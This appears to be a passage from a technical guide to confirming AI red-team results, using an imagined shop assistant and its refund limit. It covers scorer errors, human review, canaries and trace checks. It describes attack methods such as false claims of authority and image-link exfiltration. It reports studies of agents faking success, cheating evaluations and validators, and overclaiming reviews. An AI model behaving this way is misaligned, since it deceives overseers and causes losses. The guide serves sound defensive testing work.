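Errors accumulate when one result depends on several verdicts. In the shop's PyRIT run, the scorer checked the conversation after each of up to eight turns, and a single "yes" counted as a success. Suppose the scorer has a specificity of 0.95 for each reply and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it makes no mistake in eight harmless replies is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so it would wrongly report success in about 34% of the conversations in which the attack never succeeds.

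In 30 conversations that would be about ten false hits, and the shop has only nine hits, so a scorer that sounds fairly accurate could have produced all nine without a single real success. The scorer's mistakes are probably not independent, since a scorer that judges one evasive reply correctly is likely to judge the next one correctly too, and this would lower the number of false hits. But the attacking model uses the scorer's feedback to write its messages, so it may steer the conversation towards replies that the scorer gets wrong.

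The testers can avoid guessing about this by labelling whole conversations, calculating sensitivity and specificity for those, and putting the ASR of 30% into the formula as before. They can't use a specificity measured on single replies to correct a rate that counts conversations.

Requiring a "yes" from two scorers reduces false hits. If each has a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both raises specificity to 0.9975 but lowers sensitivity to 0.81. About 2% of unsuccessful conversations would then contain a false hit. The overlapping mistakes in the three-judge vote suggest that the real improvement would be smaller. Two scorers that work differently, such as a keyword search and a judge, would probably share fewer mistakes.

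### Comparing scans before and after a change

A detector's errors still matter when a team uses the same detector every time, though teams often say they don't. Suppose a new system prompt reduces the shop's ASR from 12% to 7%. If the detector is as accurate as before, the corrected rate falls from 8.2% to 2.4%. The ASR moves in the right direction but understates the improvement, because about five points of each figure are false hits that no repair can remove.

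The comparison fails if the change also affects how the assistant writes. Suppose the new prompt tells the assistant to explain the refund limit whenever it refuses. Many more refusals then mention $80, and the detector's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.90. The true rate still falls to 2.4%, but the ASR stays at about 12%. The developers would conclude that their repair had failed unless somebody labelled some of the new replies.

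## What human testers confirm and discover

Human testers still have two jobs in the shop's campaign. The first is to read the 24 scan hits and nine conversations and confirm which are successful attacks. The second is to look for ways to get a large refund that neither tool has tried, which requires working from the shop's own rules instead of only reading hits.

### From a hit to a confirmed hit

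A human tester reads the whole exchange first, because the sentence that triggered the verdict can be misleading on its own. For example, the assistant may write "I've arranged your $80 refund" and then add that a colleague has to approve it first. AI attackers also mistake a partial signal for success. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server answered "200 OK", when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

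Some trained attackers learn to produce false hits. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained one to make a model write a set phrase instead of doing its task. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. Those hits were poor evidence about the defence under test, and the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand for such tricks.

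Next, the reader writes down what counts as a successful attack. For the shop, an attack succeeds if the assistant, without staff approval, tells a customer that it has issued or will issue a refund of more than $50. This includes a promise that never leads to a payment, but not an offer to ask a colleague.

The tester then repeats the attack in a fresh session, with the test order restored, because changes left by an earlier step can make a test worthless. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was testing whether one user could delete another user's passkey, a login credential. The agent first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, which left nothing for the second user to delete. An order that has already received its $80 refund would cause the same problem. A failed repeat doesn't disprove the hit, but the tester should record how often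 the attack works.

Next, the tester sends a control prompt, the same plain request for $80 that can serve as a baseline for the garak scan. A request for a $30 refund, which the shop allows, is a useful second control because it shows how the assistant words a permitted refund. Yang and colleagues used stricter controls. Their automatic check had to detect the attack on the faulty version of a program and report nothing on the repaired version or during legitimate use.

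To isolate the cause, the tester removes parts of the prompt one at a time. A prompt that gets the assistant to issue refunds might contain a role-play, a claim to be a manager and a complaint about a late parcel. If the refunds stop only when the claim is removed, the role-play wasn't needed, and the developers should look at how the assistant treats claims of authority. The tester needs to run each shortened version several times.

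It makes sense to judge severity only after that. Severity depends on how much the shop could lose each time, how often a customer could repeat the attack and what access it requires. Lin and colleagues gave eight points for the impact of a critical weakness and one for that of an informational weakness, then added points for technical difficulty. Rewarding difficulty suits a contest between testers, but the shop should rate easier attacks as more severe because more customers can use them. The rating is also provisional until somebody has checked whether the refund tool ran.

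### Which outputs to read

With 24 hits, the readers can read them all. A full garak scan may produce thousands. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had the same problem when it searched its evaluations for cheating by models. It considered reading every transcript infeasible and gave the job to AI reviewers, with a written rubric that included examples and an "other" category for unexpected cases. People still have to check such reviewers, so a team needs a rule for choosing what to read:

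- every hit that would be severe if it were real
- a random sample of each probe's hits
- a random sample of the outputs that no detector flagged

The second sample should be drawn separately for each probe because detectors are much less accurate for some attacks than for others. In a single sample of all hits, a probe with 20 hits would also barely appear beside one with 5,000. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports a similar check of an automated comparison of security scanners. A manual review of 64 cases, eight for each combination of scanner and benchmark, upheld 52 of the automated classifications (81%). That sample is a reasonable basis for the overall figure but not for comparing the scanners, because one changed label among eight cases moves a result by 12.5 percentage points.

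Teams are most likely to skip reviewing unflagged outputs, since nothing seems wrong with them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person read 618 replies and counted 494 as successful attacks, while the automated graders counted 402. The graders missed 152 of the reader's 494. Most of the 618 replies were difficult cases on which a grader had given conflicting verdicts or none, so an ordinary scan would probably contain a smaller share of misses.

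In that review, the grader also judged each reply five times. It agreed with the reader 79% of the time when its five judgements were unanimous, but no more often than chance when they differed. This suggests that a team can find replies worth reading simply by running its judge several times and selecting those on which the verdict changes. It should keep these replies apart from the random samples, because they would distort any estimate of the error rate.

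Uneven sampling causes a similar distortion. The shop's readers look at all 24 hits but only 60 of the 176 unflagged outputs. Hits make up 12% of the scan but 29% of what they read, so the success rate in their sample isn't the success rate in the scan. To correct for this, they have to calculate the rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the scan.

garak has a tool, `qual_review`, that extracts examples from a scan's report file. According to garak's *analyze*, it highlights the probes with the most failures and prints ten positive and ten negative examples from failing probes. This is a quick way to notice a detector that flags the wrong thing. It is no substitute for the random samples, because a probe whose detector missed every success wouldn't count as failing and would therefore supply no examples. The report file should also come from the same version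 of garak as the tool.

### Two readers and a written rule

Two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it grants a refund, so the shop should write a labelling rule before they start, with examples of replies that do and don't grant one. The rule needs to cover cases such as an offer of store credit or a reply that says the refund "should be fine". The readers may want a third label for such cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a set of 400 replies that three people labelled as failed, partially successful or successful, settling disagreements by majority vote.

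At least one reader should know the refund policy well. The knowledge needed to assess harmful text may be much harder to find. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on judges and garak detectors, and acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better but required specialist expertise for some of its goals.

The two readers label the outputs separately, without seeing the detector's verdicts or each other's labels. Suppose they label the 24 scan hits like this:

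| | Second reader upholds | Second reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reader upholds | 14 | 1 |
| First reader rejects | 1 | 8 |

They agree on 22 of 24 hits, or 92%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader upholds 15 of the 24 hits. By chance, both would uphold a hit (15/24)² of the time and both would reject it (9/24)² of the time, so they would agree 53% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or 0.82. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

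Published reviews report similar values. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two people independently labelled 20% of a 600-example sample, with a kappa of 0.80. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 for three readers who labelled 100 replies, using a version of kappa for more than two people. But kappa also depends on which outputs are labelled. If the shop's readers also agree that all 60 unflagged outputs are failures, kappa for all 84 outputs rises to 0.92, although the readers are no better at judging the difficult ones. For the 60 outputs alone, chance agreement is 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

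The readers should discuss each disagreement and change the rule if it was unclear. If they change it, they also have to recheck earlier labels that the new wording affects.

A team with only one reader can at least measure that reader's consistency. The reader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* relabelled 124 replies after an interval and gave 115 of them the same label. Consistent labels can still be wrong, as can labels that two readers agree on because they share a misunderstanding. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that two experts agreed on 93% of 700 replies, yet warns against treating human labels as an absolute gold standard.

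### Fifteen hits and seven conversations

After discussing their two disagreements, the shop's readers confirm 15 of the 24 scan hits. Most of the nine they reject are refusals that mention the $80. The confirmed rate is 15 of 200 outputs, or 7.5%, which is close to the corrected estimate of 8.2%. Several of the 15 hits may depend on the same claim of authority, so the testers group them by cause before reporting them instead of counting each as a separate weakness.

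The readers find no missed successes in the sample of 60 unflagged outputs. That fits the earlier estimate that the detector missed one or two. If the 176 unflagged outputs contained two successes, there would be a 43% chance that a sample of 60 included neither.

The readers confirmed seven of the nine conversations that PyRIT's scorer marked as successful, so the scorer's mistakes can't explain all nine. In one of the other two, the assistant had passed the request to a colleague. In the other, it had offered store credit, which the shop's rule counts separately. The confirmed success rate is 23% (seven of 30 conversations), compared with the 30% that PyRIT reported. The scorer may have missed successes in the remaining 21 conversations, so seven is a minimum until somebody reads those too.

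### Bias, fatigue and distressing text

Readers who see a detector's verdict first may go along with it when they are unsure. The detector would then look more accurate than it is, because it would have influenced the labels used to test it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines this risk when people label text with suggestions from a language model. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement, which the shop could easily copy. Neither the tester who wrote an attack nor the developer who has to fix the problem should decide alone whether the attack worked.

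Reading dozens of similar refusals is tedious, and a tired reader may skim past the one reply that grants a refund. *WhoSaidIt* describes annotators working through batches of more than 10,000 labels, and in several cases the model found examples they had overlooked. Rechecking the replies on which the person and the software disagree can catch such mistakes. The shop can also mix flagged and unflagged outputs in random order and add a few from attacks known to have succeeded. A reader who misses one of those needs a break.

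Replies about refunds are unlikely to upset testers, but a general scan may include hate speech or descriptions of abuse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, role-play and have to write some of the distressing text themselves. It cites a survey of 188 content moderators in which more frequent exposure was associated with greater distress. Little research on red-teamers existed when *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) appeared, so much of the advice for them comes from content moderation.

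The precautions are fairly simple. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes encouraging testers to take breaks, limit their exposure and alternate with less harmful tasks. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. The paper also recommends paying for time instead of setting quotas. Quotas also make the labels worse because they encourage people to rush. Another reviewer should take any skipped transcript, since otherwise the worst outputs would disappear from the sample.

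### Looking for what no probe encodes

To discover something new, a tester can list the shop's rules and ask, for each one, who enforces it and what would happen if the customer did things in an unusual order. If a manager approves a $30 refund and the customer then asks to change the amount to $80, does the approval still apply? Someone who received an order as a gift may know the order number without having paid for anything. A staff member who is also a customer may be able to approve a refund to their own account. The refund staff probably know some of the tricks customers have already tried on them.

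Small faults can become serious in combination. Suppose the assistant tells customers the format of an approval code, which seems harmless, and the refund server checks only that a code has the right format, which nobody notices while customers don't know the format. A customer could then make up a code and get a refund. A scan for leaked information might report the first fault as minor and would not test the second.

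These faults are hard for software to find because each request looks ordinary and breaks only the application's own rules. Yang and colleagues tested six AI agents on 132 such faults in real open-source programs. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. The most common reason for failure, at 35%, was that the agent did not identify the relevant rule. In one program, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain a software release before it was published. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in that program but did not identify that the release was unpublished.

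The agents did better when they could recognise the program. On 20 of the faults, the discovery rate rose from 21% to 41% when the researchers restored the software's name and version. The shop's assistant has no published list of faults for an agent to remember, so the lower figure is more relevant. However, the study used ordinary programs and didn't give human testers the same task. It also doesn't show what the strongest models can do, because the provider's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

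Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that an automated attacker searches the list of harms it is given, so searching harder doesn't reveal that an entry is missing. Gaikwad compares this with a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines, which found that almost all the fraud came from faulty installation and the exploitation of human procedures, while cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics.

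To test the idea on a language model, Gaikwad ran 75 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts across the other five languages. Software translated the prompts and another model labelled the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain. Once somebody had thought of adding languages such as Yoruba and Hindi, software ran the whole experiment. A shop that had tested its assistant only in English could likewise automate tests in Spanish once somebody realised that some customers speak it.

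### How people compare with automation

The largest comparison of automated and manual testing, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. It reports that users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with automation and 47.6% of those they tried by hand. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. But automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight, so automation had far more chances to succeed.

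The users also chose their own methods, so those who wrote attack scripts may have been better attackers anyway and were probably more persistent. The researchers counted cases that combined manual and automated methods as automated, and these made up 187 of the 347 cases in that group. An attack that someone worked out by hand and then completed with a script therefore counted as a success for automation. Cases that used only automation had the highest success rate, 77%, but there were just 160 of them.

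The tasks were puzzles with a hidden string to extract, and the platform told users at once whether they had succeeded, which suits automation well. An attacker at the shop gets no such signal, and a tester may first have to decide whether splitting a refund breaks a rule. The study also comes from Dreadnode, which runs the platform and makes software for automated red-teaming. The study is decent evidence that persistence helps when success is easy to recognise, but not that a scan can replace a tester who understands refunds. Mulla and colleagues recommend using people to find promising ideas and automation to explore them.

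Nasr and colleagues found the opposite result with a different kind of comparison. More than 500 people took part in a competition with cash prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test an automated search. In each of these scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares a single run of the search on each scenario with the attempts of many people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

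A company that hires one tester therefore can't expect the results a crowd would get. Most attempts by people also fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants in a later competition succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3%.

Lin and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary security work, giving ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $59 an hour and came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The study used models from 2025, so current agents would probably do better, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions about either group.

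The weaknesses each side missed are more informative than the ranking. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with the interface, reported some minor faults on the same page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had missed. Modern browsers couldn't open the server's page, while ARTEMIS used the command line. Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so a second tester may be worth more to the shop than extra hours from the first.

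The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found all four at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had been looking in the wrong places. A tester who suspects that the shop's server doesn't check approval codes properly can give PyRIT a similar hint by setting a new objective, which PyRIT then uses to generate the wording.

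## Checking results against what the application did

Fifteen scan outputs and seven conversations remain after human review. The reviewers saw only what the assistant wrote, so none of these results yet shows that the shop lost money. To learn whether a refund went through, the testers have to check the traces and the payment records of the test copy.

### What a reply can get wrong

An assistant can report an action it never took. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, none of whom was attacking the agent. The agents failed at 1,730 of the tasks. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent ended by announcing success. One told a customer that it had sent a $686 refund to their card, but the database contained no such refund. The percentages probably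 include some cases where the agent acted but did the wrong thing, since the label required only a confident closing message and a wrong final state. Role-play attacks may make false reports more likely, because the model can continue the story without calling any tool.

A model can also refuse in its reply after it has already made a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools and tried to get them to make forbidden calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it had already made a forbidden call. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, the six models produced 219 such cases, in about 5% of the attempts. A later refusal may still keep looked-up data from the customer, but it can't reverse an $80 refund.

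The study counted attempted calls, and its tools would have returned data to anyone. A real server might have rejected many of those calls, so the 219 cases are evidence of which calls models attempt.

A refusal by the bare model is even weaker evidence. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent five models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. The requests sent with tools also named those tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

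Information that looks leaked may be invented too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned nothing usable. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value for lack of permission, agents made up a value in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the system prompt. When the tool reported a server error or a timeout, they did so in at most 1.2%. If an attacker persuades the shop's assistant to look up another customer's address and the server returns an empty field marked "ok", the assistant may well reply with a plausible address that belongs to nobody, and someone reading the reply would record a serious leak.

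### Which record settles which claim

| Claimed failure | Where to look | What the testers need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secret or system prompt | Replies, searched for canaries | The planted string, in a reply to someone with no right to it |
| Forbidden action | Tool-call trace and database | A completed call and the change it made |
| Access to another customer's data | The server's permission log | A decision to let this customer read that record |
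| Indirect prompt injection | Retrieval log | The hostile text, in what the model received before it failed |
| Data sent to an outsider | Log of a server the testers control | An incoming request that contains a canary |
| Unsafe output on a web page | A browser that opens the page | A script from the reply, running on the shop's page |

### Canaries for leaks

A canary is a unique planted string. If it appears where it should not, that proves a disclosure. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random string of 16 letters and digits into the system prompts of 363 models, along with an order never to reveal it. An AI attacker steered by a researcher extracted the string from 296 of them. About 5 × 10²⁸ such strings are possible, so a model could not have guessed the right one.

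The software between the attacker and the models removed the string from everything the attacker saw. The shop should do the same, because an attacking model that knows the canary could include it in a message, and the assistant might repeat it.

Without a canary, testers have to judge whether a supposed system prompt is genuine. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and reported leaks in 81% to 93.5% of them, depending on the platform. The researchers asked developers to confirm the text where they could. Otherwise, they repeated the attack ten times and accepted the text only if the same content appeared at least seven times and two reviewers agreed. This is a sensible way to discard random inventions, but a model can also invent the same text repeatedly if it is easy to guess,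 such as an instruction telling a shop's assistant to be polite and protect customers' privacy.

The shop can put a different canary string in the system prompt, the second test customer's address and a help page for staff, so that a leaked string shows where the text came from. The search should also cover simple disguises, such as the string reversed or with spaces between its characters, which an exact match would miss.

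A canary can only prove a leak of the text around it. If the assistant paraphrases its refund instructions without the string, the search misses the leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that getting a model to reveal a random string also doesn't show that it would consistently reveal meaningful data, such as a real address.

### Database state for actions

When a test involves an action, the trace shows whether the assistant called the tool, what arguments it passed and how the server responded. Testers still need to check the database, because a server can respond "ok" without making the change.

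They also have to decide exactly what to look for. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the system after the call, and warns against merely checking that a record exists. The server might have created a refund record and then failed to send the payment. For the shop, the condition could be:

effect = payment completed AND total refunded on the order > $50 AND no staff approval on file

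Using the total also catches split refunds. If the shop allows those, the testers can check each payment instead. The approval has to come from the staff system's records, since the model may have filled in the approval field of the call.

This condition detects only harm that someone anticipated. A broader method is to compare the entire database before and after each attempt. *Agent-Diff* (2026) evaluates agents by these differences, and *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the final database with the one that a correct run would have produced. At the shop, such a comparison might reveal that an attack that failed to get a refund had changed the delivery address.

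### Permissions, retrieved text and outgoing data

A permission log records which account asked for which data and whether the server allowed it. But many assistants use a single service account for every lookup. That account is always allowed to read the order, and the log contains nothing about the customer in the chat. The shop's developers have to pass the customer's identity with each request, both to enforce the rule and to make the log useful.

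When an indirect injection fails, testers should check the retrieval log to see whether the hostile instructions reached the assistant. If they put the instructions into a delivery note and the assistant behaves normally, it may never have opened the order, or the application may have cut off the note after the first hundred characters. In either case, they haven't tested whether the assistant resists the attack. If the attack succeeds, they should repeat it with a harmless note. If the assistant pays both times, it has a problem that the hostile note didn't cause.

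Data can also leave without the assistant mentioning it. A reply may, for example, contain a link to an image on an attacker's server, with a customer's address built into the link, and the browser will send the address when it loads the image. Testers can set up their own server to stand in for the attacker's and watch for a request that contains the canary. They have to add this server to the test network's short list of allowed connections, or the barrier will block the request and make the application look safe. A request without the canary proves little, because security software and chat programs often open links automatically.

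A detector for unsafe output can find a script in a reply, but most websites convert scripts into harmless text before displaying them. Opening the chat page in an automated browser shows whether the script runs.

### Dolan-Gavitt's validators

Testers increasingly use AI agents to find vulnerabilities, but these agents also report things that did not happen. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt described how the company XBOW deals with this. Because of a misplaced quotation mark in its command, one agent read the password file on its own machine but appeared to have read the one on a server.

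Dolan-Gavitt pointed out that because vulnerabilities are rare, even an accurate judge would report mostly false alarms. XBOW therefore asks the agent for a specified kind of evidence and checks it with ordinary code, rather than asking a language model whether the vulnerability is real.

If the agent reports that it can run a script on somebody's website, it must provide a link. A validator program opens the link in an automated browser and checks that a particular pop-up appears on the right site. If the agent reports that it can send commands to a database, it must provide two requests that should make the database wait, one for one second and the other for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. If the owner cooperates, XBOW plants canaries on the server, in its database or on an internal website.

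The agents found ways to cheat. One submitted a link that contained the script and never touched the target. Another exploited a security setting that XBOW had switched off in its own browser, and rewrote the browsing history so that the pop-up seemed to come from the right site. In a third case, the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as proof, but such a message was too easy to produce. Canaries were harder to fake because an agent can't predict a random string.

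XBOW used these methods on software from Docker Hub, a public collection of packaged programs. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities to the people responsible and had about 650 more issues waiting. The slides don't give the number of rejected reports, so readers can't use them to confirm the "zero" in the title. According to the slides, some validators also have "somewhat higher" false-positive rates. Dolan-Gavitt had an interest in the result, as XBOW makes the agent. The argument for checking evidence with code doesn't depend on XBOW's totals, though. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he gave his audience "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

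Validators can't tell whether the owner intended a behavior. Some home storage devices are designed to let users read every file, so retrieving a canary from one of them is not a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt listed violations of business rules among the hardest to check automatically. XBOW did find one in Redmine, a project-management program, after people had placed canaries by hand where a user should not have been able to see them. The shop's rule is easier to check because a short program can compare a payment with $50.

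### NVISO's access-control test

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, published by the security company NVISO in February 2026, describes a small test that shows how much a verdict can fail to establish. The test used a chatbot with three tools, for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool. The application told the model the user's role at the start of each message, but no code checked whether the user was allowed to use a tool.

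NVISO attacked the chatbot with Promptfoo, whose judge passed 93.33% of the tests. A manual review found one more failure, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages fit 15 tests, with one failure before the review and two after. When Promptfoo revised its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies, the adjusted pass rate fell to 73.3%, which would be four failures. With so few tests, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

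In one failure, the user asked for a spreadsheet of airline contract rates. The chatbot replied "Here is the content" and gave a list of booking procedures with no rates. The judge counted this as a successful attack because the output "claims to have retrieved and shared real content". But the tools returned only made-up data. The chatbot may have called the document tool and passed on whatever came back, which would be a real breach of the access rule. Or it may have written the list without calling any tool. The published exchange doesn't show which happened, but the trace would.

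The test works well for NVISO's purpose, which was to demonstrate the tool. A team that uses the same method on its own application could put a different canary in each made-up document. If a canary appears in the reply, the model must have received that document. The team should also check the tests that passed, since a chatbot can refuse to share a file it has already fetched.

### Matching each output to its trace

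For all these checks, testers need to know which log entries belong to which output. The scanner's connector usually creates a random code, called a request identifier, for each request. It sends the code in a header, a field sent with the request but separate from the customer's message, and saves it with the reply. The application copies the code into every log entry for that request, including those for tool calls and permission checks. Putting the code in the prompt would be easier, but the model would read it and might respond differently.

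Payment systems often drop identifiers that they don't recognise. The shop's testers therefore create 200 test orders, one for each output of the scan, so that the order number on a refund identifies the prompt. For PyRIT they need one order per conversation and a turn number in the log. Matching refunds to prompts by time is a last resort and becomes unreliable when several requests run at once.

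Even with perfect matching, parts of the application can distort the results:

- An input filter may block the prompt and return a standard refusal, which shows nothing about how the model would have replied. An output filter can replace a promise with a refusal after the refund has gone through.
- A cache stores replies and reuses them when the same prompt arrives again. Five hits on one prompt may then be five copies of a single reply, which makes the attack look more dependable than it is. Four of them will also have no tool call in their traces, even if the first one led to a refund.
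- A retry sends a request again after an apparent failure. If the first request had in fact worked, one output can have two refunds behind it, so the testers should count outputs with a refund separately from refunds.
- A timeout makes the scanner give up while the server is still working. The scanner records an error, and the refund goes through a few seconds later.

The testers can turn off the cache for the scan and should log what each filter received and returned. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* also describes changes that become visible only after a delay. The shop's testers should therefore check the payment records again some time after the scan ends, before they restore the test orders.

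### Effects with the wrong cause

A record of the effect can mislead if something other than the attack caused it. CAISI found this when it reviewed its tests of AI agents for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. In one set of tests, an agent had to attack a server through a specified flaw, and a program checked for the expected effect, which was sometimes that the server stopped responding. Several models crashed the server by sending it more data than it could handle, and the program recorded a success even though they hadn't used the specified flaw. At least 4.8% of the logs from those tests contained successes that came from this kind of cheating.

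Planted strings did not prevent cheating either. In another set of tests, taken from old hacking competitions, CAISI found four cases in which a model had searched the internet for the secret string or for instructions. Other people had published solutions to the same puzzles. Agents also found one string that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. A team could have the same problem if it reuses canaries from an earlier campaign or stores them in a document that the assistant can search.

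At the shop, an $80 refund might appear in the records because a colleague approved it while testing the staff account, or because an earlier attempt had already changed the order. In either case, the final reply and database could look the same as after a successful attack. To rule this out, the testers need the full transcript, including the system prompt and every message, tool call and tool response.

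CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks of these transcripts may miss rare behaviour. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes AI reviewers that received the whole transcript and returned the numbers of the suspicious messages, so that a person could go straight to them. CAISI averaged the confidence of several reviewers and kept the cases that scored at least 5 out of 10. According to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI has since contributed to a paper with the UK's AI Security Institute on building such tools, and the institute has also developed Inspect Scout, an open-source program for the same purpose.

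The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the attempt had succeeded, and CAISI got better results by giving them the recorded score. Advani measured the same weakness by asking five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, to tell false claims of success from true ones. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to believe a confident closing message. The shop should therefore use a program to check the payment records for whether a refund went through, and use AI reviewers to find out how it happened.

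An AI reviewer's account of its own work also needs checking. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 68% of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it had skipped some. If the shop gives an agent 200 traces to read, somebody should check its tool calls to see how many it opened.

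### Three refunds in 200 outputs

The shop's testers start with the 15 scan hits that the readers confirmed. In nine, the assistant wrote that it had issued the refund or would do so, but made no tool call. In four, it called the refund tool, but the server rejected the call because the approval field was empty. In the remaining two, the assistant filled in the approval field itself, and the server paid the refund.

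The testers then search the payment records for all 200 test orders, including those whose replies no detector had flagged, and find a third refund. The trace shows that the assistant called the tool with the approval field filled in, and the server paid $80. The assistant then wrote that it could not refund more than $50 without a colleague's approval. The detector found no refund in that reply, and a person reading only the reply would have missed it too.

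| Who or what decides | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| garak's detector | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| The readers | 15 of 200 | 7.5% |
| The payment records | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |

The lowest rate doesn't make the other two wrong. The readers correctly counted the replies that grant a refund, but most of those replies didn't result in an actual refund. A shop that worries about having to honour its assistant's promises should look at the 7.5% rate. The last row answers the original question of whether a customer can get the money.

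The records can add cases to the list of confirmed hits as well as remove them. If the testers had looked up only those 15 outputs, they would have found two refunds and missed the third.

PyRIT's conversations led to refunds more often. Of the seven that the readers confirmed, four ended with an unapproved payment above the limit. The testers also checked the other 23 orders and found no refunds. The success rate is therefore 30% according to PyRIT's scorer, 23% according to the readers and 13% (four of 30) according to the payment records.

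The traces of these four conversations, like those of the three scan refunds, show that the assistant filled in the approval field and the server accepted it without looking for a staff member's approval. Making the server look up the approval would stop all seven payments.

### When detector, reader and records disagree

The shop can sort all 200 outputs by comparing the three results. The last two rows apply when logs are missing, which did not happen in this scan.

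| Detector | Reader | Records | Outputs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Upheld | Refund paid | 2 | The attack got the money; look for the fault in the server and the model |
| Hit | Upheld | Call rejected | 4 | The model gave way and the server stopped the payment |
| Hit | Upheld | No tool call | 9 | The assistant made a false promise but no payment |
| Hit | Rejected | No refund | 9 | The hit was false; correct the detector |
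| No hit | Not upheld or not read | Refund paid | 1 | The reply concealed a payment; check every order in future scans |
| No hit | Not upheld or not read | No refund | 175 | The attempt did not get the money |
| Any | Any | Trace missing, payment records complete | – | The payment is settled, but its cause is not |
| Any | Any | Both missing | – | Nobody knows whether a refund went through; repeat the attempt |

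For the nine false promises, the testers may want to distinguish "I have sent the refund" from "I will send it". *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts an answer as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the answer reports an action or result that would have needed it. Statements of intent don't count. Code can search the log for tool output, but a person or a judge has to read the answer to see what it reports.

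Missing logs are easy to mistake for evidence that nothing happened. Suppose the records for 20 of the 200 attempts were lost, and the other 180 included three refunds. The true number of outputs with a refund could then be anything from three to 23, or 1.5% to 11.5%. Leaving out the 20 gives three of 180, about 1.7%, but this assumes that the lost attempts were like the rest. They may not have been, because a server that is too busy to write its logs is also likely to cause timeouts and retries, which are when a reply is most likely not to match the payment.

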